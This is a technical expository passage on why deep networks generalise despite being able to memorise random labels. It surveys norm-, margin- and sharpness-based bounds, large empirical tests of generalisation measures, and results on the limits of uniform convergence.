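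Simon and colleagues favour accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. This preference is reasonable because a worst-case bound has to cover data distributions that never occur in practice, which tends to make it loose, while a calculation for typical cases can come close to the measured error. Valle-Pérez and Louis take a middle position, suggesting that a proof may matter more for theoretical insight than for practical uses such as choosing an architecture.

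A theorem that bounds a model's error doesn't necessarily identify what makes the error low. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with the support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. Its error has a valid bound proportional to the size of its weights. But dividing all the weights by ten after training changes no predictions, yet it reduces the formula's value to a tenth. The size of the weights results from the data and the algorithm, and does not itself make the error low.

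"In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization" proposes judging theories by their predictions across many experimental settings and counting the worst setting instead of the average, because a measure that predicts well on average may still fail completely when the width of the network changes. By this standard, none of the 24 measures tested in the paper did better than a coin flip.

An average-case calculation could be enough to explain the contrast between natural and random labels. It would have to use the architecture, the training algorithm and a description of the data to predict an error of about 14 per cent for the small Inception network on natural labels and 90 per cent on random ones. Its approximations would need testing, since no proof would guarantee them. The calculation could also underestimate the error on random labels, which a valid bound would not do, so theorists would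 have to show that their method gives the right answer in both cases.

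## Bounds from capacity, weight size and margin, and how they fared in tests

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a network's error on new data, given by its training error plus a complexity term. The oldest complexity terms describe a whole model class or a training algorithm, so they have the same value whether the labels are natural or random. Later terms depend on the trained weights, which can differ between the two cases.

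### Rademacher complexity, VC dimension and uniform stability

For a problem with two classes, the Rademacher complexity of a model class $\mathcal{H}$ on the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ is

$$\text{Rad}(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \big(\sigma_1 h(x_1) + \dots + \sigma_n h(x_n)\big)\Big]$$

Each $\sigma_i$ is a random label, +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $h(x_i)$ is the classifier's answer, also +1 or −1. Their product is +1 when they agree and −1 when they differ. The average of this product over the inputs is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a classifier that matches half the labels. The supremum is this average for the best-matching classifier on a given set of random labels, and the expectation averages the result over all such sets.

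A class with only one classifier has a Rademacher complexity of 0. For a million classifiers and 50,000 inputs, the complexity is at most about 0.024. If a class can produce every labelling, some classifier always matches the random labels perfectly, so the complexity is exactly 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect a value near 1 for networks that fit random labels. A standard theorem bounds the true error by the training error plus the Rademacher complexity, plus a small term that shrinks as $n$ grows. When the complexity is 1, this bound is at least 100 per cent for both natural and random labels.

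The VC dimension leads to the same result. Neyshabur and colleagues cite a formula for networks whose units replace negative values with zero, in which the VC dimension is proportional to the number of layers times the number of weights, up to logarithmic factors. That product is about 7 million for the network with three hidden layers in the randomisation experiments, compared with 50,000 training images.

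Uniform stability describes the training algorithm instead of the model class. An algorithm $A$ is uniformly stable with constant $\beta$ if

$$|\ell(A(S), z) - \ell(A(S'), z)| \le \beta$$

for every example $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. Here $\ell$ is the loss of the trained model. The expected generalisation gap is then at most $\beta$. Since the condition covers training sets with all possible labels, $\beta$ is the same for natural and random ones.

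For an algorithm that can memorise, $\beta$ is also as large as it can be. If two training sets differ only in one image's label, "cat" in the first and "truck" in the second, a network that fits the first set predicts "cat" for that image and a network that fits the second predicts "truck". When the loss counts errors, the loss on this image with the label "cat" is 0 for the first network and 1 for the second, so $\beta$ is 1.

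Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer had used uniform stability to bound the generalisation error of stochastic gradient descent by the number of training steps. Zhang and colleagues, who include Hardt and Recht, note that this analysis allows neural networks only a very few passes over the data. Unlike uniform stability, weaker kinds of stability take the labels into account. But the weakest is equivalent to bounding the generalisation error, and Zhang and colleagues say it has been difficult to use.

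### From the size of the class to the size of the weights

A class that can fit anything may contain smaller classes that cannot. Consider linear predictors, which give an input $x$ the score $\langle w, x\rangle$. Suppose that the weight vector $w$ has a length of at most $B$ and every input has a length of at most $\rho$. The $w$ that best matches the random labels points in the direction of $\sum_i \sigma_i x_i$, so the Rademacher complexity is

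$$\frac{B}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i x_i\Big\| \le \frac{B\rho}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The inequality holds because inputs with random signs largely cancel, so the length of their sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The number of weights does not appear in it, so a predictor with millions of small weights can have low complexity.

To apply this to a trained model, theorists define a series of classes with increasing limits $B$ and use the complexity of the smallest class that contains the model. If fitting random labels requires larger weights than fitting natural ones, the bound is larger for random labels.

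Weight size has to be compared with the margin, which is how far the correct class's score exceeds the highest other score. Multiplying all the weights of a linear predictor, such as a linear support vector machine, by the same positive number doesn't change its predictions. It also multiplies every margin by that number, so the ratio of weight size to margin stays the same.

### The spectral-norm and margin bound

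Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, extended this approach to networks with many layers. Their theorem says that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every network and every margin threshold $\gamma > 0$ satisfy

$$\Pr[\text{error}] \le \hat{\mathcal{R}}_\gamma + \tilde{O}\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\, R_A}{\gamma\, n}\ln W + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}\right)$$

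where the spectral complexity $R_A$ of a network with weight matrices $A_1, \dots, A_L$ is

$$R_A = \Big(\rho_1 s_1 \times \dots \times \rho_L s_L\Big)\Big((b_1/s_1)^{2/3} + \dots + (b_L/s_L)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

The symbol $\tilde{O}$ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The other terms are as follows:

- $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_\gamma$ takes the place of the training error. It is at most the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less, so correct answers with a narrow margin can count against the network.
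- $s_i$ is the spectral norm of layer $i$, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch any vector. $\rho_i$ is the corresponding factor for the layer's nonlinear function, which is 1 for the function that replaces negative values with zero. The product over all layers limits how much the scores can change when the image changes slightly.
- $b_i$ measures how far the weights of layer $i$ are from a reference matrix $M_i$, which the theorist fixes in advance. Bartlett and colleagues use zero for AlexNet. In that case $b_i$ is the length of each unit's list of incoming weights, added up over the units in the layer.
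- $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the sum of all squared input values in the training set. It grows as $\sqrt{n}$, so the whole complexity term shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ if $R_A/\gamma$ stays fixed.
- $W$ is the largest layer width, counting the input as a layer. It enters only through its logarithm.

A larger $\gamma$ lowers the complexity term but raises $\hat{\mathcal{R}}_\gamma$. Since the theorem covers all thresholds at once, we can choose the best one after training. Nagarajan explains that the bound needs $R_A$ because a formula with the margin alone would be invalid, since scaling up the weights could make the margins as large as we like.

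The product of spectral norms comes from the proof, which approximates every network in a class by one from a finite list. An approximation error in one layer passes through all later layers, each of which can stretch it by up to its spectral norm. Bartlett and colleagues also prove that if we restrict only this product, the Rademacher complexity of the class grows in proportion to it. A smaller bound would therefore have to use more information about the network.

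Behnam Neyshabur and co-authors derived a similar bound by the PAC-Bayes method, with this factor in place of the second bracket:

$$L\left(\sum_{i=1}^L \frac{W\,\|A_i - M_i\|_F^2}{s_i^2}\right)^{1/2}$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This version depends directly on the number of layers and the width. Bartlett and colleagues show that it follows from their own bound and is never tighter.

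### Natural and random labels compared

Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with natural and with random labels, using plain stochastic gradient descent without regularisers. The raw margins looked similarly distributed for both. When they divided each margin by $R_A\|X\|_2/n$, as the theorem suggests, the two distributions separated, with smaller margins for random labels. The product of spectral norms also tracked the difference between test and training error, while the sum of squared weights did not. This product kept growing after the difference had levelled off, but dividing it by the margin removed the growth.

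Predictions with larger margins were more stable under noise. When Bartlett and colleagues added slight noise to the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, the predicted label changed for 5.86 per cent of them, compared with 0.04 per cent of high-margin images.

Normalised margins distinguish generalisation from memorisation less well when the networks are trained on different datasets. The margins for CIFAR-100 with natural labels were about as small as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels. Bartlett and colleagues consider this consistent with the large test error on CIFAR-100. But a network can still learn a good deal about new images from CIFAR-100's natural labels, which is impossible with random labels. Small normalised margins can therefore indicate either memorisation or a hard task.

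Neyshabur and colleagues compared four measures on VGG networks that combine the weights in different ways. One multiplies the layers' Frobenius norms, and another multiplies their spectral norms. The other two are path norms, which multiply the weights along each path from an input to an output, then add up the absolute values or the squares of these products. Natural and random labels differed most in how complexity grew with more examples when it was measured by the Frobenius version or the path norm with squares.

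Neyshabur and colleagues also tested cases between the two extremes. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with natural labels plus a varying number of images with random labels. All the networks fitted the natural labels perfectly, but test error and the norm-based measures both rose with the number of random labels fitted. This is better evidence than a comparison of the two extremes, because the measures tracked gradual changes in generalisation. However, the networks with more random labels also had more examples to fit, which could have raised the norms by itself.

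The measures did worse when the networks differed in size. On MNIST, 32 hidden units were enough to fit the training data, yet test error kept falling as the networks got wider. The norm-based measures fell up to 128 units, but some then began to rise. The path norm with squares appeared to do better, but the corresponding bound also includes the number of hidden units, and with that factor the bound no longer explained the improvement.

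The bounds are also far too large to guarantee anything. Hsu, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Generalization bounds via distillation*, calculated one for a ResNet, a convolutional network in which some connections skip layers. Its test error was 6.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 0.8 per cent on MNIST. The bound was about $10^{15}$, while the actual gap was about $10^{-1}$. If the bound fell as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with everything else fixed, shrinking it to the size of the gap would take $10^{32}$ times as many images. In practice the weights also change as data is added, and some of these bounds grow.

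These bounds are loose partly because they multiply together each layer's worst case. If each layer can stretch a vector threefold, the product is 6,561 for eight layers and about 43 million for sixteen. But the layers may not all stretch a real image by the maximum. Bartlett and colleagues ask whether an average over the data could replace the worst case.

### Bounding a network through a simpler copy

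Distillation means training a simpler network to reproduce the outputs of a more complex one. Hsu and colleagues started with a copy of the trained network and gradually increased a penalty on its complexity while keeping its outputs close to the original's. The bound fell by a factor of roughly $10^{10}$ with hardly any change in training or test error. This shows that much of the original complexity was unnecessary for the predictions. But a bound that falls from $10^{15}$ to about $10^5$ is still vacuous.

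Their theorem gives a guarantee for the original network $f$ as well as for its simpler copy $g$:

$$\Pr[f \text{ errs}] \le 2c\,\Phi_m(f,g) + \frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big(1 - p_g(y_i \mid x_i)\big) + \text{complexity terms}$$

The first term contains $\Phi_m$, the average difference between the two networks' output probabilities on $m$ artificially generated images. The second term is small if the copy gives a high probability $p_g$ to the correct label of each training image. The bound also has a term for the complexity of the original network, which shrinks as $m$ grows. Generated images need no labels, so using more computation to generate them can reduce this term.

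The constant $c$ limits how much more common any real image can be than its generated counterpart. Hsu and colleagues generate half of the images as uniform noise and the other half by adding noise to training images. They prove that $c$ is then 4 plus a term that shrinks as the training set size $n$ grows, provided that the density of real images varies smoothly. But a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the term shrinks no faster than about $n^{-1/3074}$ and barely changes for any realistic $n$.

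Fully connected networks with widths of 64, 256 and 1,024 trained on MNIST had different normalised margin distributions before distillation and nearly the same ones afterwards.

It also made them more sensitive to random labels. Hsu and colleagues randomised 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the labels, and even 25 per cent shrank the margins significantly. They describe the margin distribution as collapsed to zero at every level of randomisation. This response may be too strong, because Zhang and colleagues found that test error rises steadily with the share of random labels, so a network trained with 25 per cent of them still generalises to a considerable extent. A measure that has already collapsed at that point can detect random labels but is of little use for judging how much a network has learned despite them.

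### Sharpness

Sharpness measures how much the training loss can rise when the weights change slightly. Nitish Keskar and co-authors proposed it after noticing that networks trained with large batches generalised worse. In the version that Neyshabur and colleagues used, the sharpness of a network with weights $w$ is approximately

$$\max_{|\nu_i| \le \alpha(|w_i| + 1)} \hat{L}(w + \nu) - \hat{L}(w)$$

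where $\hat{L}$ is the training loss, $\nu$ the change in the weights and $\alpha$ a small constant. A network has low sharpness, or lies in a flat region, if no small change raises the loss much. The idea is that weights which need less precision store less information about the training set.

If sharpness indicates poor generalisation, networks that have memorised random labels should be sharper than those trained on natural labels. This was true of larger networks, but among smaller ones the networks that had memorised random labels were less sharp. Sharpness can also change when a network's predictions don't, for example when one layer's weights are multiplied by ten and the next layer's are divided by ten.

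Neyshabur and colleagues therefore combined sharpness with weight size in a PAC-Bayes bound. If we add random Gaussian noise $\nu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every weight, the expected error of the noisy network is at most

$$\hat{L}(w) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\nu[\hat{L}(w+\nu)] - \hat{L}(w)}_{\text{expected sharpness}} + 4\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} + \ln\frac{2n}{\delta}\right)}$$

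except with probability $\delta$. More noise lowers the last term but usually raises the sharpness, so neither quantity is informative without the other. Neyshabur and colleagues plotted the two against each other for different amounts of noise. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, networks trained on random labels had larger norms than those trained on natural labels. The combination thus separated the two cases where sharpness alone had failed, although it did not explain why very wide networks generalise better.

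### Large tests of the measures

Most of these results come from small sets of networks. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 measures on over 10,000 networks. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with each of the 2,187 combinations of three values for seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimiser (the training algorithm). The other networks came from repeat runs and tests on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers.

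Training stopped when the loss reached 0.01. With a fixed number of passes instead, some networks would have fitted the data more closely than others, and the training loss itself would have predicted generalisation.

Jiang and colleagues scored each measure by Kendall's rank correlation, which checks, for every pair of networks, whether the one with the higher value also has the larger generalisation gap. A score of 1 means that every pair is in the right order, 0 is chance level and −1 means that every pair is in the wrong order. They also calculated a controlled score, which compares only networks that differ in a single setting and averages over the seven settings. A measure that recorded depth and was otherwise random would get 0.362 on the first score but only 0.11 on the second.

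| Measure | Overall score | Controlled score | Depth only | Dropout only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | −0.251 | −0.154 | −0.909 | 0.000 |
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 | −0.762 |
| Distance of weights from their starting values | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 | −0.833 |
| Size of weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 | −0.516 |
| Inverse margin | 0.124 | 0.121 | 0.758 | −0.593 |
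| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 | 0.270 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 | −0.076 |
| Sharpness bound | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.816 | −0.359 |
| Sharpness scaled to each weight | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 | 0.148 |
| Actual gap plus random noise | 0.714 | 0.487 | 0.717 | 0.657 |

The last row is a benchmark, in which the noise has a standard deviation of two percentage points. The best measure in the table is a version of sharpness that allows larger changes to larger weights. It beat the benchmark on the controlled score but not on the overall score, for which it ordered about 74 per cent of pairs correctly. The amount of random variation in the gradient at the end of training also did fairly well, scoring 0.311 overall.

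The spectral-norm bound put only about 23 per cent of pairs of networks in the right order. Deeper networks generalised better in this set, but the bound's product of layer norms tends to grow with depth. Dropout generally reduced the generalisation gap while increasing the norms. A bound can be valid and still rank networks in the wrong order, so these results do not contradict the theorem.

Jiang and colleagues left random labels out of these tests because they regard training with different shares of random labels as an artificial way to produce networks that generalise differently. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict how ordinary networks perform, but it means that a high score shows only that a measure can rank networks trained on natural labels. It does not show that the measure can distinguish those networks from ones that have memorised random labels.

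A measure that succeeds at one of these tasks can fail at the other. The spectral-norm bound was larger for random labels in the experiments of Bartlett and colleagues, but it ranked networks trained on natural labels in almost the reverse of the correct order. One version of sharpness was the best measure for ranking networks, while a closely related version gave the wrong order for natural and random labels in smaller networks.

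Dziugaite and colleagues judged 24 measures by their worst result instead of their average, using about 1.6 million comparisons between pairs of networks. The networks in each pair differed in only one of learning rate, width, depth, training set size or dataset (CIFAR-10 or SVHN). The researchers trained ten networks with different random starts for each setting and discarded comparisons where the difference in generalisation was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 328 of the 4,000 width comparisons remained, because most changes in width made little difference to generalisation.

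Every measure predicted the wrong direction for all random starts in at least one comparison. Most did well when only the training set size changed, although some products of Frobenius norms failed even there. Changes in width and depth were difficult for all the measures, but some based on PAC-Bayes bounds did well in many of these comparisons. Norm-based measures predicted the effect of the learning rate better than the others did. As in the results of Jiang and colleagues, path norms and PAC-Bayes measures of flatness did well on average, and spectral norms did poorly.

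The worst-case standard is less decisive for the contrast between natural and random labels, where the small Inception network's test error rises from about 14 per cent to about 90 per cent. A measure could separate these two cases even if it failed to rank two networks with similar errors. Dziugaite and colleagues did not test this, because they did not vary the share of random labels.

### Re-tests from 2025 and 2026

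*How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) returns to combining sharpness with a second quantity. It describes the earlier comparison by Neyshabur and colleagues as mainly qualitative, and notes that the two combined measures in the large study, the PAC-Bayes bound and the sharpness bound, had controlled scores of only 0.360 and 0.398. Both merge sharpness and weight size into a single number by a fixed formula, so another combination might do better. The 2026 study evaluates many pairs of sharpness and complexity measures, but again only on the original datasets, not on random labels.

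*Position* (2025) argues that many generalisation measures are fragile, and it does consider label noise. Changing only the learning rate of Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, reversed the path norm's trend with training set size, although the networks generalised about equally well. This happened even though path norms were, on average, among the better measures in both large studies.

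Several PAC-Bayes measures calculated from the weights were less sensitive to such settings, but they typically did not respond to corrupted labels. This conflicts with the clear separation that Neyshabur and colleagues found when they plotted sharpness against weight size, though the measures and set-ups differ. A measure calculated from trained weights can depend on the labels. If its value hardly changes when the labels are corrupted, it distinguishes natural from corrupted labels no better than Rademacher complexity does, even if it ranks networks trained on natural labels well.

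## Limits of uniform convergence, and bounds that follow the training algorithm

Bounds based on weight norms and margins apply uniform convergence to a restricted class of networks, such as those whose norms stay below some limit. These bounds turned out to be vacuous, and using a better norm to choose the class may not fix this. In 2019 Nagarajan and Kolter constructed models that generalise well, but for which uniform convergence gives a vacuous bound however small we make the class.

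### Bounds that rise with more data

In their MNIST experiments, they trained on one example at a time and stopped when 99 per cent of the training examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples $n$ grew, the test error fell, but the spectral-norm bound and its PAC-Bayes counterpart rose. At the rates they measured, 16 times as many examples would cut the test error to less than a third of its original value and make the bounds more than six times as large.

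Both bounds are divided by $\sqrt{n}$, but they still grew because the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$ and the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$. A more favourable margin threshold did not help much. With the median margin as the threshold, which counts half of the training examples as errors, the bounds still grew as $n^{0.48}$.

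The standard loss drives weights towards infinity, so it might have caused the growth in their distance from their starting values. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore repeated the experiment with squared error, which does not have this effect. The distance still grew as $n^{0.35}$, while the test error fell as $n^{-0.38}$.

Larger batches and shallower networks gave better results. The table shows the power of $n$ with which each quantity changed.

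| Network | Test error | Bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Five layers, batch size 1 | −0.43 | at least 0.68 |
| Five layers, batch size 32 | −0.44 | −0.23 |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 units | −0.35 | −0.066 |

So the bounds do not always rise, but in each of these settings they did not fall as fast as the error. If a network memorised its examples, we would expect its complexity measure to grow as fast as the number of examples. Locus Lab, Kolter's research group, explains that the bounds falsely indicate that these networks simply memorise each new example, although the labels are natural and the test error is falling.

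### A linear classifier that defeats uniform convergence

To rule out a better choice of class, Nagarajan and Kolter considered the smallest class that could work. They let the theorist ignore a fraction $\delta$ of all possible training sets and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm produces from the rest. A smaller class would leave out some of these classifiers, so restricting the class by a norm cannot give a tighter uniform bound.

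Their example has two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input has two parts:

- The signal $x_1$ has a few coordinates and equals $2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt{n}$. It determines the label exactly.
- The noise $x_2$ has $D$ coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than $n$. Each coordinate is an independent Gaussian number with variance $32/D$, so the squared length of $x_2$ is about 32.

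A linear classifier starts with zero weights and takes one gradient step, which adds $y_i x_i$ to the weights for each training example. The resulting weights are

$$w_1 = 2nu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^n y_i\, x_{2,i}$$

The signal weights $w_1$ point in the right direction. The noise weights $w_2$ are a sum of the noise in the training examples and don't help classify new ones. The table gives the classifier's score multiplied by the correct label, so a positive number means a correct answer.

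| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

A training example's noise is part of $w_2$, so it contributes its own squared length of 32. The noise in a new example is unrelated to $w_2$ and contributes a random number with a standard deviation of $32\sqrt{n/D}$. If $D$ is 1,024 times $n$, the standard deviation is 1, and the classifier misclassifies about 3 in 100,000 new examples.

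The last row of the table is the trap. Take the whole training set $S$, keep the signals and labels, and reverse the sign of all the noise. The classifier gets every example in this new set $S'$ wrong. This makes uniform convergence fail in three steps:

1. Gaussian noise is equally likely to have either sign, so $S'$ has the same distribution as $S$. It is as typical a training set as any other.
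2. The theorist may ignore a fraction $\delta$ of training sets, but it must be the same fraction for all classifiers. If $\delta$ is 1 per cent, the chance of ignoring $S$ is at most 1 per cent, and so is the chance of ignoring $S'$. At least 98 per cent of the time, both remain.
3. The classifier trained on $S$ is then in the class, and the guarantee has to hold for it on $S'$. Its error there is 100 per cent and its true error is close to zero, so the bound must be close to 100 per cent.

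Nagarajan and Kolter prove that for any $\epsilon$ above zero and any $\delta$ up to $1/4$, if $D$ is large enough, the generalisation gap is at most $\epsilon$ but the tightest uniform bound is at least $1-\epsilon$. The result also covers bounds that give each classifier its own value, such as the spectral-norm bound, and the two main ways of turning a PAC-Bayes bound for a randomised network into one for a single network.

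We can repeat the arithmetic with labels decided by coin flips, so that the signal no longer predicts them. The contributions to $w_1$ then nearly cancel, but $w_2$ alone fits the training set. The complexity term below is the norm-based one for linear predictors, which is the length of the weights times the length of an input, divided by the margin and by $\sqrt{n}$.

| | Labels set by the signal | Random labels |
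|---|---|---|
| Training margin | 36 | 32 |
| Length of the weights | $6.0\sqrt{n}$ | $5.7\sqrt{n}$ |
| Complexity term | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Test error | almost 0 | 50 per cent |

The complexity term does not depend on $n$ and is nearly the same in both columns, because most of the weight vector's length comes from noise in both cases. The norm therefore barely distinguishes generalisation from memorisation in this example.

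The theorem concerns two-sided bounds on the difference between training and true error, but a guarantee only has to rule out a true error much higher than the training error. In this example, the error on $S'$ is instead higher than the true error. Nagarajan and Kolter state that their result would not apply to a one-sided bound, and that uniform convergence may still work for training with explicit regularisation such as weight decay. Their result doesn't contradict the classical theorem linking uniform convergence to finite VC dimension, because that theorem is about all data distributions and this example has only one.

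### Two spheres in a thousand dimensions

A second example uses a neural network and has no separate noise coordinates. The inputs lie on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and the label is which sphere the input lies on. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units on training sets of 4,096 to 65,536 points. The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.5}$, where $n$ is the number of training points.

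They then moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and gave it that sphere's label. The network misclassified all of these points, even with about 60,000 of them. Plots show that the decision boundary usually runs between the spheres near a randomly chosen point, but near a training point it bulges so far outwards or inwards that the matching point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side. Because the points are spread evenly over both spheres, the moved set has the same distribution as a fresh training set, so the argument from the linear example applies.

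With an outer radius of 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified both the test points and the moved points perfectly, so the lower bound on uniform convergence disappeared.

Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many small fluctuations around the training data. The large-scale shape would account for the low test error, and the fluctuations would make uniform bounds useless. This is plausible but unproven for networks trained on photographs. A proof of the same kind would require a set of images that the network misclassifies but that looks like an ordinary random sample of photographs.

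### The argument from noisy labels

A simpler argument, based on label noise, leads to a related conclusion. Suppose the training data and new data contain the same unpredictable noise, so no model can have an error rate below $q$ on new data. A model that interpolates has zero training error, so its generalisation gap is at least $q$, however much data it was trained on. If 20 per cent of labels are unpredictably wrong, even the best possible interpolating model has a gap of 20 percentage points.

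For such models, a theory has to show that the error on new data comes close to $q$, rather than that the gap shrinks to zero. Random labels are the extreme case. With ten classes, $q$ is then 90 per cent, and no model can achieve a lower error on new data.

*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2019) proves a stronger statement for linear regression with more weights than examples. Under suitable conditions, the expected squared error of the smallest-norm exact fit on new data tends to the variance of the noise, the best possible value. But for any class that contains the fitted model more than two thirds of the time, the uniform bound stays above 1.5 times that variance. *Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) similarly shows that any bound of a commonly used type must sometimes be very loose for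 this fit.

The noise argument is weak when the labels are nearly clean, because $q$ is then close to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example is more troubling, because uniform convergence fails there even without label noise.

### Applying uniform convergence to a surrogate

Negrea and colleagues respond that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. They compare the trained model $h$ with a surrogate $Q$, a second model that behaves similarly but depends less on the details of the training set. The expected gap then splits into three parts:

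$$\mathbb{E}[L_D(h) - L_S(h)] = \mathbb{E}[L_D(h) - L_D(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[L_D(Q) - L_S(Q)] + \mathbb{E}[L_S(Q) - L_S(h)]$$

The first part is the difference in true error between the model and its surrogate, the second is the gap between the surrogate's own true and training errors, and the third is the difference in training error between the surrogate and the model. Uniform convergence is needed only to bound the second part.

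In the regression example, the surrogate is the fit we would get if we removed the noise from the training labels. Its gap shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, if the inputs meet certain conditions. The other two parts together tend to the noise variance. Uniform convergence thus explains how the model learned the signal, but we need a separate calculation to show that fitting the noise added little test error. If the labels are pure noise, the surrogate always predicts zero and has hardly any gap, so nearly all of the trained model's gap comes from fitting the noise.

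Their second example imitates the construction of Nagarajan and Kolter. Inputs are strings of $2d$ bits, and the label indicates whether at most half of the bits are ones. An artificial learning algorithm returns a rule that labels every input correctly except those made by flipping every bit of a training input. The rule almost never errs on new inputs, but it gets the flipped training set entirely wrong, so uniform convergence fails.

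The surrogate in this case replaces the first $k$ bits of each training input with random bits, drawn afresh for every prediction. This is enough to obscure where the bad points are. For 50,000 training inputs of 1,000 bits each and $k = 30$, Negrea and colleagues' formula gives a bound of about 0.24 percentage points.

The method depends on finding a good surrogate. The equation above becomes a tautology if the surrogate ignores the training data, because its gap is then zero on average, or if it equals the trained model, because its gap is then the original one. Constructing the two successful surrogates requires knowing exactly where the noise or the bad points are, which nobody knows for a network trained on photographs. Bounds for compressed or randomised networks follow a similar strategy, and Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that these bounds may succeed because compression or randomisation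 suppresses the small fluctuations.

### One-sided bounds for interpolating models

Another reply is to use a weaker form of uniform convergence. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) studies a noisy regression problem in which the smallest-norm exact fit is known to approach the best possible error. In this problem, bounding the difference between training and true error over all predictors of limited norm cannot establish any learning, but a bound that covers only those with zero training error can explain why the smallest-norm fit succeeds.

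This restriction avoids the problem in the linear example. The classifier trained on $S$ misclassifies every point in $S'$, so a bound that covers only models that fit their training data perfectly does not have to hold for that classifier when $S'$ is the training set.

In *Optimistic Rates*, Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2021) extend the approach to predictors with any training error. An optimistic rate is a bound that becomes tighter when the training error is low. Their bound, for linear regression with Gaussian data, has no hidden constants or logarithmic factors, and they describe this as crucial for understanding interpolation.

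Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example shows why constants matter so much. A classifier that uses only the noise weights $w_2$ also fits every training example, but has a 50 per cent error rate on new ones. Its complexity term is 1.00, compared with 0.94 for the classifier that generalises. A one-sided bound that covers all perfect fits with complexity up to 1.00 must therefore be at least 50 per cent. Only a bound accurate to within about 6 per cent could distinguish the two classifiers. For deep networks, norm-based bounds are many orders of magnitude too loose for this.

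### Limits on bounds that make no assumptions about the data

In 2023, Gastpar and colleagues defined a model class as estimable if some formula, given the training set and the trained classifier, reliably comes close to the true error for all algorithms and all data distributions. They proved that no such formula exists in the overparameterised setting, so no bound there, however it is derived, can be close to the true error in every case.

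Take $d$ images that a network can label in every possible way with two classes, and train it on half of them. Two very different situations can produce the same training set and the same trained network:

- The network's answers on the other half are all correct, because the algorithm happened to favour the right labelling. The true error over all the images is zero.
- Chance determined the correct labels of the other half. The network gets about half of those images wrong, so its true error is about 25 per cent.

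A formula that uses only the training set and the network gives the same value in both cases, so it is wrong by at least 12.5 percentage points in one of them. The theorem shows that any formula that avoids such errors for algorithms that favour the right labelling makes them for nearly half of all combinations of interpolating algorithm and labelling.

The proof gives equal weight to every labelling of the images, and nearly all labellings look random. A bound that is valid for all of them has to allow for the network memorising random labels, so it is loose when the labels are natural. The theorem does not apply to bounds that make assumptions about the labelling, such as that similar images tend to share a label.

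Bounds can also be improved by taking the training algorithm into account, but Gastpar and colleagues show that an algorithm that learns some distributions well cannot have a bound that is tight for all of them. In their example, a hidden linear formula, computed modulo 11, gives each input a label from 0 to 10. Any two such formulas agree on only one input in eleven, so a learner that picks a formula has a true error of either zero or about 91 per cent.

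Suppose a learner favours certain formulas and the training data fit one of them. The learner will choose that formula, but a different one could have produced the same data. Any estimate of the learner's error will then be off by at least 45 percentage points more than 40 per cent of the time. By comparison, a coin flip between estimates of 0 and 91 per cent would be wrong half the time.

These theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network trained on CIFAR-10. Gastpar and colleagues suggest that tight bounds can be obtained either by stating which data distributions the bound is meant for or by making assumptions about the algorithm that rule out this kind of learning. They acknowledge that other researchers may not care whether a bound is tight across all distributions. That objection is fair if the goal is to certify one network, but weaker if the goal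 is to explain generalisation, because the assumption that makes a bound tight is then a central part of the explanation.

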